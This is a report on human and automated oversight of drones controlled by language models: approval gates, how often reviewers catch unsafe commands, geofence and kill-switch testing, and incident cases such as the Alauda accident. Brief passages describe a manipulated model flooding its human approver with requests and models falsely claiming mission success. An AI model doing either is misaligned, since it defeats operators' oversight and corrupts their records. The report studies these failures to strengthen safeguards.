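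Body sensors and eye tracking showed no significant difference in workload, which was generally normal. A computer model had predicted overload even with the smaller fleet. Adams and colleagues say their results "debunk" the theory that more drones make a pilot perform worse, but a test of six pilots using one company's highly automated drones is too narrow to establish that. Some pilots were also slow to notice a weather report that should have made them pause the fleet, and a few still hadn't done so more than two minutes later. In other field trials described in *GURU*, one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, but the supervisor's workload repeatedly exceeded the overload threshold.

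How often drones need a decision, and whether several need one at once, seem to matter more than the number of drones. In an online experiment reported in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), median workload scores were 66 and 72.5 in the simpler scenarios. They rose to about 85 when several events happened at once and at least one drone responded wrongly. Showing each event beside the drone's response, such as "strong wind: drone 4 is returning", reduced information overload.

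A faulty or manipulated model can also overload the human approver by sending request after request. Kodathala and colleagues recommend limiting how many requests can wait at once, merging duplicates and locking out an agent after repeated refusals. Even with these limits, flooding a simulated human approver with requests succeeded in 45% to 60% of their trials. A burst of requests is therefore a reason to pause the agent and investigate, while its drones follow the fallback the operator approved before take-off.

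## How often people catch an unsafe command

A secure approval channel helps only if the person using it notices a bad command, and experiments with AI agents suggest that people often don't. In three experiments from 2026, reviewers caught between 14% and 60% of the errors and unwanted actions that researchers had planted. The largest experiment by far had the lowest rate. None of the three involved people approving a language model's drone commands. The nearest evidence comes from people who watched automated drones or reviewed software agents' work.

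### Drone experts who accepted a false detection

In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang looked for automation bias in 78 online workers and seven people with drone experience, including pilots and developers. Each worker watched one 90-second recording of a simulated search by several drones, and each expert watched all five recordings. In one recording, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began tracking it. Five of the seven experts believed that a person was there, even though the drone's camera view was on the screen.

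The workers answered questions about the conditions, the drones' movements and whether the drones had acted correctly. They got 23% right when the drone had made the false detection, compared with 62.5% in a recording where a drone responded correctly to mist. Different people watched the two recordings, so some of the gap may not be due to automation bias. Failing to look at the camera view doesn't explain most of the mistakes, because about 81% of those who saw the false detection said they had checked the video or wanted to. Many complained that objects in the video were hard to recognise.

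Two other recordings each showed one true event and one false one. When the screen gave only brief labels, 64% of workers noticed both events and understood the drones' responses, compared with 48% when it gave detailed explanations. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse. But every worker saw some form of explanation, so their data support only the narrower claim that workers did worse with detailed explanations than with brief ones. The groups were also small, averaging about 16 workers per recording.

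An experiment with a web-browsing agent suggests the same thing. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster than with the old display, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident that the agent was right when they missed an error. In an earlier round, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A drone operator could make the same mistake by accepting a sensible explanation of why a route avoids a road without checking whether it does.

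### Approving first or vetoing afterwards

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared three ways for one operator to run several simulated vehicles in a search for targets. The operator controlled the vehicles manually, approved each of the software's proposals before it took effect, or let the software act unless the operator vetoed it. Approval beforehand gave clearly better performance than either alternative, according to Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*. This supports approval gates, but performance on a search task doesn't measure what share of unsafe proposals the operators stopped.

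Later experiments for the US Air Force showed that careful checking takes time. In one, described in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013), people planned routes for one or three simulated drones with software that was sometimes wrong. They took longer when the software did more of the work, because they were verifying its suggestions. An approval gate may therefore save less time than its designer expects, unless the operator stops checking.

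In two further experiments, people assigned tasks to drones and then rerouted the drones. They did better when both steps were automated to a similar degree. When the levels differed, people sometimes acted on a false belief about what the software was handling. An operator could be confused in the same way if a command server makes some route changes by itself and holds others for approval, because the operator might wait for an approval request when the server has already made the change.

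The number of vehicles also matters, but the limit depends on the job. Porat and colleagues asked five experienced military operators to check 13 health readings on each of five simulated drones against a paper list. Checking each drone took about five minutes, so a new fault could go unnoticed for most of a round of about 25 minutes. With better tools and moderate automation, an experienced operator could supervise up to 15 drones, but could manage the missions and cameras of only three. Approving an agent's plans is closer to managing a mission than to watching for a low battery, so three is probably the better guide.

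Time pressure makes unsafe commands harder to catch. Porat and colleagues also describe a 2010 experiment by Cummings and colleagues in which software proposed new plans at different rates. Rapid replanning raised the operators' workload and made the whole system perform worse. This is another reason to limit how often an agent can ask for approval.

### What users of software agents approve

The largest experiment comes from Anthropic, whose AI programming agent, Claude Code, can ask permission before it runs a command. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a programming task and replaced the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

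An AI classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Adding human review to the classifier would have helped little, because the testers stopped only six of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5%.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most permission requests with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage anything of their own. But the measurement is simple, and even if the testers had done much better, they would still have approved most of the dangerous commands.

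In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, and a perfect reviewer would approve those too, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The two percentages don't measure the same thing, because a plan gives users more to disagree with, including choices that are safe. They do suggest that people engage more with a plan than with a stream of single commands.

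*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a much higher catch rate among 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. Some of the seven posed little danger. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, for example, but only a fifth let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

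Another group set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money, and blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions when asked. The experiment can't show why they were more lenient, and Yan recruited some of this group later, so the comparison is not fully random. The "never" rules blocked everything they covered. Similarly, a firm boundary set before a drone takes off is more dependable than a rule that leaves the operator to decide on each crossing.

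Programmers did worse than Yan's participants when an error was hard to see. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six tasks with a programming agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests missed, and participants knew those tests covered only the basics. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. An operator's confidence in a flight plan is therefore weak evidence that the plan is safe.

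| Experiment | Reviewers | What they had to catch | How often it occurred | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | A dangerous command | Once per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | A hidden defect in code | 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
| Yan | 34 people approving every action | An action outside the assigned task | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |

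### How far this applies to drones

No single number from the table can be applied to drone operators. A route on a map is easier to judge than a line of code, and an operator who could lose an aircraft or hurt somebody has more reason to look carefully. People can also be right most of the time when they have a specific question to answer, as in the Duke University video test.

Other differences make the drone operator's job harder. A programmer can read a command for as long as necessary, but a drone operator has limited time because the drone uses its battery while it waits in the air. The operator may also be unable to see the error, even with more time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong value in a low-level command.

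The finding most likely to carry over to drones and robots is that people's attention declines as routine requests accumulate, because that decline doesn't depend on what the requests are about. It may not follow the same curve, though. The field trials of the farm system SAUCF came closest to testing this, but they did not measure how many bad plans reviewers caught.

### When a person trusts a wrong display

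In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew had the final decision. They checked for the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft, received no reply and fired.

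A British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. It had not prepared them well to recognise false alarms. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the missing signal seemed to confirm that the aircraft was a missile. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its path changed. The following month, another Patriot misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

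Unlike someone clicking through harmless requests, the crew in the Tornado case knew how serious the decision was, but they had too little time and too little information from outside their display. A drone operator who has seconds to approve an avoidance manoeuvre, with only the drone's telemetry to go on, is in a similar position. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) warn that people could surrender their judgement to automated nuclear warning systems in the same way.

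### When the person's answer is the error

In the Patriot case the computer made the first mistake, but a person can also turn a machine's safe action into an unsafe one. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without hurting anyone.

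The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, has not yet determined the cause. Five other vehicles, apparently with human drivers, also passed the bus, and the local school district had reported other Waymo cars doing the same. Whatever the investigation finds, the car was safe until it received the answer. One remedy would be to let one person's answer stop a vehicle immediately, but require a second check before an answer can send it past a possible hazard. The extra delay would matter little for a car waiting behind a school bus.

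Press accounts also blamed a remote worker for an earlier incident, in January 2024, when a Waymo car moved forward at a red light in San Francisco. Waymo's crash report, collected by the road safety regulator NHTSA (2024), confirms that the car moved. It braked for a moped, whose rider then fell without touching the car. But the report is partly redacted and does not mention a remote worker, so the Austin case is much better evidence of human error.

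Remote workers can also cause problems by answering too slowly. During a power cut in San Francisco, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights, but some first sent confirmation requests to remote workers. The Verge's *Waymo explains Saturday's self-driving shutdown in San Francisco* quotes the company as saying that a spike in requests created a backlog, and that the delays added to congestion. Jamming or a sudden gust could make a whole fleet of drones send requests for help at once, and a team sized for the average number of requests would be too small to handle them.

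### What helps people catch more

People do sometimes stop a serious machine error. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system showed five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. Unlike the Patriot crew, Petrov had a second source to check the display against and a reason to doubt the warning.

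Independent information also helps in less dramatic cases. The programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied readily identified a defect when a failed test exposed it. Showing a failed automatic check on the approval screen could similarly help a drone operator catch an unsafe command.

Knowledge of the work also helped. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, compared with 17% for beginners, though each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Teaching an approver about flying, local obstacles and the job itself is therefore probably more useful than extra practice with the agent.

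Reducing the number of requests should help, but the evidence is less clear than the usual advice suggests. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, which could reflect the number of requests, general tiredness or both. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of programmers, lists the effect of repeated requests as a hypothesis to test. In Yan's experiment, a third group saw only 10 requests instead of 18 because a model approved the safest actions for them. They blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, no better than the 59.6% among people who saw every request, though 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone.

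Too many requests also drive people to stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that human review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do (some reports belong to both groups). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data showing that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, so they may be replacing approval with another kind of supervision. This kind of supervision is riskier with a drone, because its mistakes may be impossible to undo.

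A system should not ask for approval less often just because a person has approved many requests in a row. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software workers, warns that repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. If the software learns from those approvals, it will relax its checks just as the person stops paying attention.

Training with planted errors is the most promising kind. After participants completed their first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed them how their solutions had performed. The share of hidden defects that participants fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so ordinary practice may explain some of the gain.

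The benefit of seeing a failure may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. The size of the drop is uncertain with so few cases, but the result favours small, regular exercises over one long course. The exercises must not be able to move a real drone. Anthropic avoided the equivalent risk by changing only the text its testers saw, so approving the dangerous command did not run it.

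Reviewers also need time. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went on fixing the defect, so forcing everyone to wait five more minutes would not necessarily produce the same result.

### Rare errors among thousands of good plans

Even a good reviewer faces a difficulty that comes from arithmetic. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 flight plans and 20 are unsafe. A reviewer catches 70% of the unsafe plans and wrongly rejects 2% of the good ones:

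unsafe plans caught = 20 × 0.70 = 14

unsafe plans approved = 20 − 14 = 6

good plans rejected = 9,980 × 0.02 ≈ 200

The reviewer rejects about 214 plans, of which only 14, or 6.5%, are unsafe. Rejecting the other 200 delays or cancels safe flights, and a manager who looks only at those flights may press the reviewer to approve more plans.

The 70% is probably too high, because people tend to miss things they rarely see. Only one plan in 500 is unsafe, so someone who reviews 120 an hour will see one about every four hours. In Yan's experiment, more than a third of the actions should have been blocked. The experiment with the rarest errors had the lowest catch rate, though it differed from the others in many ways. If the reviewer caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, about 17 of the 20 unsafe plans would get through.

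Sorting the plans first could make better use of the reviewer. Suppose automatic checks pick out 500 unusual plans, including 18 of the 20 unsafe ones, and drones fly the other 9,500 without human review. The table compares the results, assuming the reviewer still wrongly rejects 2% of good plans.

| Plans the person reviews | Share of unsafe plans caught | Unsafe plans that fly | Good plans rejected | Share of rejections that are right |
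|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 13.6% | 17.3 | 200 | 1.3% |
| All 10,000 | 70% | 6 | 200 | 6.5% |
| The 500 unusual ones | 70% | 7.4 | 10 | 57% |
| The 500 unusual ones | 85% | 4.7 | 10 | 61% |

Sorting cuts the number of plans to review by 95%, from 10,000 to 500, and makes most rejections correct. But it is slightly less safe if the reviewer is no more careful than before, because two unsafe plans never reach them. A reviewer who checks every plan and catches 70% of the unsafe ones lets six through. To match that after sorting, the reviewer has to catch 14 of the 18 unsafe plans they see, or about 78%. They can spend 20 times as long on each plan without increasing the total review time.

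## Testing the checks and reading the results

The reviewer's 70% in that example was an assumption. An operator who wants a real figure has to measure it, and also has to test the geofence, the failsafes and the kill switch. The operator can do much of this testing before anything flies.

### From single rules to a caged drone

It makes sense to run the cheapest tests first, because a fault that takes minutes to fix in the code could cause the loss of a drone in flight.

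| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Single rules | The code accepts and refuses the right values | Whether the rule suits the job, or what the drone does after a refusal |
| Simulated aircraft with real autopilot software | The parts work together over a whole mission | Faults in real radios, motors and sensors |
| Injected faults | What happens if telemetry stops or the server crashes | Faults that nobody thought to inject |
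| Real vehicle in a cage | The kill switch stops real motors | Radio range, wind, and stopping distance at full speed |
| Open flight | How the system works where people will use it | Very rare failures, unless the drone flies for thousands of hours |

To test a single rule, an engineer gives the code a value and compares the result with the correct one. The most useful values are awkward ones, such as a point exactly on the boundary or a command with no height. Another is "not a number", a special value that can result from a failed calculation. In most programming languages, checking whether this value is greater than 120 returns "false", so a rule that refuses heights greater than 120 metres would accept it.

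Simulation can miss faults that are common in the real world. *HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a take-off bug that affected about one in seven real take-offs but never appeared in the simulator. Twenty real take-offs would have had a 95% chance of revealing it. *COR – Containment requirements*, from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), requires applicants who rely on simulation to show that the simulated environment is valid.

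Engineers can inject faults in the simulator first and then on a real drone. For example, they can freeze the telemetry, slowly shift the reported position, crash the server in mid-flight or block the radio link. The CAA's guidance on flight testing, *GM1 Article 11 Annex E*, recommends such tests for systems that act only when something else has failed. Geofences and kill switches work similarly, so an hour of flight in which the drone never reaches the fence provides almost no evidence that the fence works.

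Testers should also trigger violations deliberately rather than wait for the model to misbehave. In July 2023, the US Air Force tested a software "watchdog" by programming a drone's autonomous software to fly out of its permitted airspace. DVIDS's *First autonomous flight advances AI proving ground forward* reports that the watchdog took over each time the drone was about to cross the boundary and sent it to a safe point. The tests covered five flights and 2.7 hours, but the article doesn't give the number of attempted crossings, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from it.

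In *Safe Experimentation with LLM-Controlled UAVs*, Harris (2025) reports a similar result for a drone with an independent run-time monitor. The monitor prevented violations in four scenarios, including a search controlled by a language model and a flight through a narrow air corridor. Harris's company makes the monitor, and he too doesn't report the number of attempts.

A cage makes it safe to cut power to real motors, but it limits the drone's speed. The drone in the geofence example needed 37.5 metres to brake from 15 metres per second, but would need only 0.7 metres from 2 metres per second. A successful test at the lower speed therefore does little to show whether the margin is large enough for the higher one.

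### Open flight under SORA

In Europe, operators of riskier flights generally need an authorisation, usually based on a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). EASA adopted SORA 2.5 in *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), which also left version 2.0 in force.

EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets out the method in ten steps. The operator describes the flight, then rates two risks. The risk to people on the ground depends on the drone's size and speed and on how many people are below. The risk of hitting a crewed aircraft depends mainly on the airspace. Together, the ratings give a level from I to VI, called the SAIL. At higher levels, loss of control must be rarer and the operator must provide more evidence. At level III, the limit is one loss of control per 1,000 flight hours, according to EASA's *Means of Compliance to Special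 Condition Light UAS* (2022).

SORA's definition of loss of control includes any situation whose outcome "highly relies on providence" and any unplanned termination of the flight, even inside the permitted area. Using the kill switch in an emergency therefore counts as a loss of control, even if the switch works and nobody is hurt.

SORA also rates each safety measure on how much it reduces the risk and how good the evidence for it is, and the lower of the two ratings counts. Even an excellent geofence gets the lowest rating if the only evidence is the operator's own declaration.

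For the more demanding ratings, the operator must show that its emergency procedures work. It can use flight tests in areas with few people and little air traffic, or a simulation it has shown to be valid. It must record the expected and actual results of each test.

### Deciding what counts as a pass

Testers should define what counts as a pass before the first test, because results are often ambiguous. When four researchers reviewed 29 of the *HIFuzz* tests, they initially agreed on only 17. In three tests the pilot used the kill switch, and the drone responded differently each time. In one it landed at once, in another it flew home, and in the third it resisted the pilot's commands and crashed. Flying home did no damage, but the reviewers still counted it as a problem because the pilot had asked for something else.

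Testers should score the test from the autopilot's and server's logs, never from the model's own report. In the DroneServer trials, models claimed success in half of the missions that failed. If the test involves a false position, the autopilot's log will also be wrong, so testers need a separate measurement, such as one from cameras around the cage.

### Testing the person

A tester can measure how well a reviewer works by putting plans with known faults into the normal queue. The fault might be a route that crosses the wrong field or is too low to clear a mast. Software must prevent any drone from flying these plans, whatever the reviewer decides. The tester records whether the reviewer rejected each faulty plan and how long the decision took, and also counts the good plans that the reviewer wrongly rejected.

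The planted errors have to be rare, as real ones are. If one plan in 100 contains a planted error and the reviewer handles 120 plans an hour, testing the reviewer on 30 errors takes 25 hours. If the reviewer catches 21 of them (70%), the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%, so a cautious operator should plan for 50%.

The slowest response times matter more than the average. If a drone can safely wait two minutes for an answer, the useful figure is the share of answers that take longer.

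The people in the test should be those who will do the job. EASA tells applicants to plan flight tests assuming that operators may use pilots with limited experience. A developer who built the approval screen will probably find errors on it more easily than a farmer.

People also make mistakes with the controls, and *HIFuzz* was designed to find them. Fuzz testing gives a system many varied inputs to find which ones make it fail. Chambers and colleagues applied the method to human actions after one of their drones crossed a geofence in 2023 and climbed to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400. The pilot had not set the drone to respond to a breach and had left the throttle slightly too high.

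The researchers first simulated both the pilot and the drone. Software changed flight modes, moved the throttle or cut the motors at different moments. They tested 700 of about 160,000 possible combinations, then chose 29 informative cases for two members of their team to repeat with a real radio controller and a simulated drone. They judged 19 of these cases problematic, which gave them a list of faults to fix. In some tests, for example, the autonomous software competed with the pilot for control because it failed to detect that a person had intervened. The 19 out of 29 is not a failure rate, because the researchers had looked for abnormal cases.

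The tests with people also led to better remedies. Pilots often set the throttle slightly wrong because they were busy supervising several take-offs. The researchers decided a reminder would not be enough and redesigned the take-off so that pilots no longer had to move the throttle. When they published, they had flight-tested only one of the resulting fixes on a real drone. Later work such as *SaFliTe* (2026) uses a language model to choose useful tests for drone software, but it examines flight conditions rather than human mistakes.

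### What a clean record proves

The DroneServer trials produced 62 refusals in 62 attempts. The true failure rate could be zero, but the trials can't prove that. Suppose the server fails on a fraction *p* of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of 62 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)⁶². The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)⁶² = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/62) ≈ 4.7%

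A server that failed on one attempt in 25 could therefore have produced the same record. A common shortcut, the "rule of three", divides 3 by the number of clean attempts, which gives 4.8% for 62 attempts.

| Clean attempts | Upper 95% limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 62 | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 attempts with no failures. One failure raises the total needed to about 4,700.

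Aviation regulators apply the same arithmetic to flight hours. As proof of reliability from testing alone, the CAA asks for 30 hours without a failure at SAIL I, 300 at SAIL II, 3,000 at SAIL III and 30,000 at SAIL IV. For a drone that flies for 20 minutes at a time, 3,000 hours means 9,000 flights. An operator can build up the hours gradually. In the CAA's example, a company approved to fly over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre completes 3,000 hours without losing control, and may then fly over areas with up to 5,000.

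Changing the system can invalidate earlier test hours. EASA requires the applicant to finalize the design before test flights begin and to justify any later change. In extreme cases, a change means starting the flights again. Switching to a new language model doesn't change the geofence, so earlier tests of the geofence's rules still count. But the new model may send different commands and produce more approval requests, so the operator should repeat the tests of whole missions and of the reviewer.

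Repeating one scenario adds less evidence than the number of attempts suggests. A fixed rule normally gives the same answer to the same input, so the hundredth identical command tests almost nothing that the first did not. Statisticians can estimate how many independent attempts a set of repeats is worth:

effective attempts = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the total number of attempts, *m* is the number of repeats of each scenario, and *r* measures how similar the repeats are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose a team runs 10 scenarios 30 times each. If *r* is 0.5, the 300 attempts are equivalent to about 19 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 14%. If *r* is 1, they are equivalent to only 10, and the limit is 26%.

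All 62 DroneServer attempts came from one mission, to a point 50 kilometres away. The 4.7% limit is therefore too optimistic for forbidden commands in general. A target one metre outside the fence, or a route that cuts across a corner, would test different parts of the code. Testing 62 different commands would have given stronger evidence.

Some methods give better evidence about software than even 3,000 varied attempts. The CAA notes that operating hours are not an accurate way to assess software and recommends methods such as model checking, in which a program searches every state the software can reach. Model checking is practical for a short geofence rule.

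### When two checks share a weakness

A person and a geofence, like two human approvers, add the most protection when they fail independently. If a reviewer misses 30% of unsafe flights and a geofence independently misses 5%, the share that gets past both is:

0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015, or 1.5%

A shared false position breaks this calculation. Suppose engineers measured the 30% and the 5% with true positions, but in real use one unsafe flight in ten involves spoofing that misleads both the fence and the reviewer's map. Both checks miss all of those flights:

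0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.015 = 0.1135, or about 11%

That is more than seven times the original estimate, although each check works exactly as it did in testing.

The CAA has a stricter rule for flights where leaving the permitted area would be much more dangerous than staying in it. A single failure, in the drone or in any outside system it depends on, must not take the drone beyond the safety buffer around that area. Engineers can test for shared weaknesses by disabling one part at a time, such as the satellite receiver, a battery or the map file, and noting which checks stop working. If two checks fail together, engineers shouldn't multiply their miss rates to estimate how often both will miss.

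### The Alauda accident

On 4 July 2019, the Australian company Alauda demonstrated a 95-kilogram quadcopter, the Airspeeder Mk II, to about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. A pilot flew it by radio, without AI, but the flight depended on a kill switch, as many AI experiments do. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) published its investigation in *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021).

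About 65 seconds after take-off, the aircraft stopped responding. The pilot told a colleague, who tried the kill switch, but it had no effect. The aircraft climbed for more than four minutes to about 8,000 feet and entered controlled airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. When its battery ran down, it fell into a field 40 metres from occupied houses, without hurting anyone.

The AAIB concluded that the aircraft had lost its radio link, probably because of interference or a fault in its control system. Investigators could not establish which, partly because the aircraft carried no flight recorder.

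The aircraft's design let it keep flying uncontrolled after it lost its link. It levelled itself and kept its last throttle setting, which was enough to make it climb. It had no satellite positioning, so it could not use a geofence or return home by itself.

Alauda claimed "a huge level of built-in technical redundancy" in its safety documents, partly because the kill switch had its own battery and radio frequency. But the switch's electronics shared a box with the flight controls, and investigators found poor workmanship in both. The radio link to the switch was one-way, so the crew could not tell whether the switch was still connected. If the switch failed, the motors kept running. The AAIB thought a switch that cut the power when it failed would have been safer, because the aircraft was supposed to stay over an area clear of people.

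The switch had worked on the ground before take-off. But when Alauda's staff checked radio reception around the site the day before, they tested only the main control link. The control box was outside the aircraft during this test, so they could not learn whether the aircraft's aluminium frame blocked the signal. The box came from a second aircraft that had made a hard landing that day, and nobody inspected it in detail before moving it. A range test of the switch in the finished aircraft might have revealed a weak signal, but it would not have revealed a part that came loose in flight.

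The safety zone also left too little time for people to react. At the permitted speed of 11 metres per second and height of 20 metres, the aircraft would travel 22 metres after losing power. The buffer was 45 metres wide, which left 2.1 seconds for the pilot to notice the problem and tell his colleague, and the colleague to enter a command on a laptop. Investigators calculated from video that the aircraft had reached 25 metres per second. At that speed it would have crossed the whole buffer even if the power had gone off immediately.

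The CAA had approved the flight the day before without inspecting the aircraft or meeting the company. It relied on Alauda's documents, which made several untrue claims, including that the Australian regulator had assessed the aircraft. The AAIB made 15 recommendations, including data recorders, radio tests for safety systems, and a physical inspection and test flight before the CAA approves an unfamiliar aircraft.

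Forty-eight days after the accident, Alauda reported to the CAA that the crew had chosen not to use the kill switch because the aircraft was over the crowd. The chief pilot later confirmed that this was incorrect. Operators therefore need recorded data to check people's accounts as well as the model's output.

### What to record and when to stop

Testing continues once the drone is in regular use. Harris proposes that the monitor log every intervention and the rule that triggered it. The operator should also record the number of missions and approval requests, because ten blocked commands in 20 missions is a much higher rate than ten in 2,000.

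The limits in the table are suggestions, not legal requirements. The response to a breach follows the CAA's guidance for test flights, which requires investigating the root cause after any breach or loss of control.

| What to record | What it may reveal | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked commands, with their values and the rule | A confused or manipulated model | Pause the agent if it sends the same forbidden command three times in a row |
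| Geofence breaches and losses of control | A check that failed | Ground every drone with the same software after one |
| Manual overrides and the reason for each | A danger that the automatic checks missed | Treat an override that prevented harm as a breach |
| Approval times and decisions | A reviewer who approves without reading, or cannot keep up | Pause new missions if answers take longer than the drones can wait |
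| Planted errors caught and missed | Falling attention | Stop relying on the reviewer if the catch rate falls clearly below the planned rate |
| False alarms | A check that people will be tempted to turn off | Ground the drone if anyone has disabled the check |

A few planted errors can be enough to show that a reviewer's performance has dropped. A reviewer who still catches 70% of unsafe plans has about a 5% chance of catching four or fewer out of ten planted ones. A result that poor is a good reason to reduce the number of requests or add a second reviewer before flights continue.

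If no commands were blocked, someone may have switched off the geofence. To test for this before each flight, the server can run a forbidden target through its checks without sending the command to the drone. If the server accepts the target, the drone should stay on the ground.
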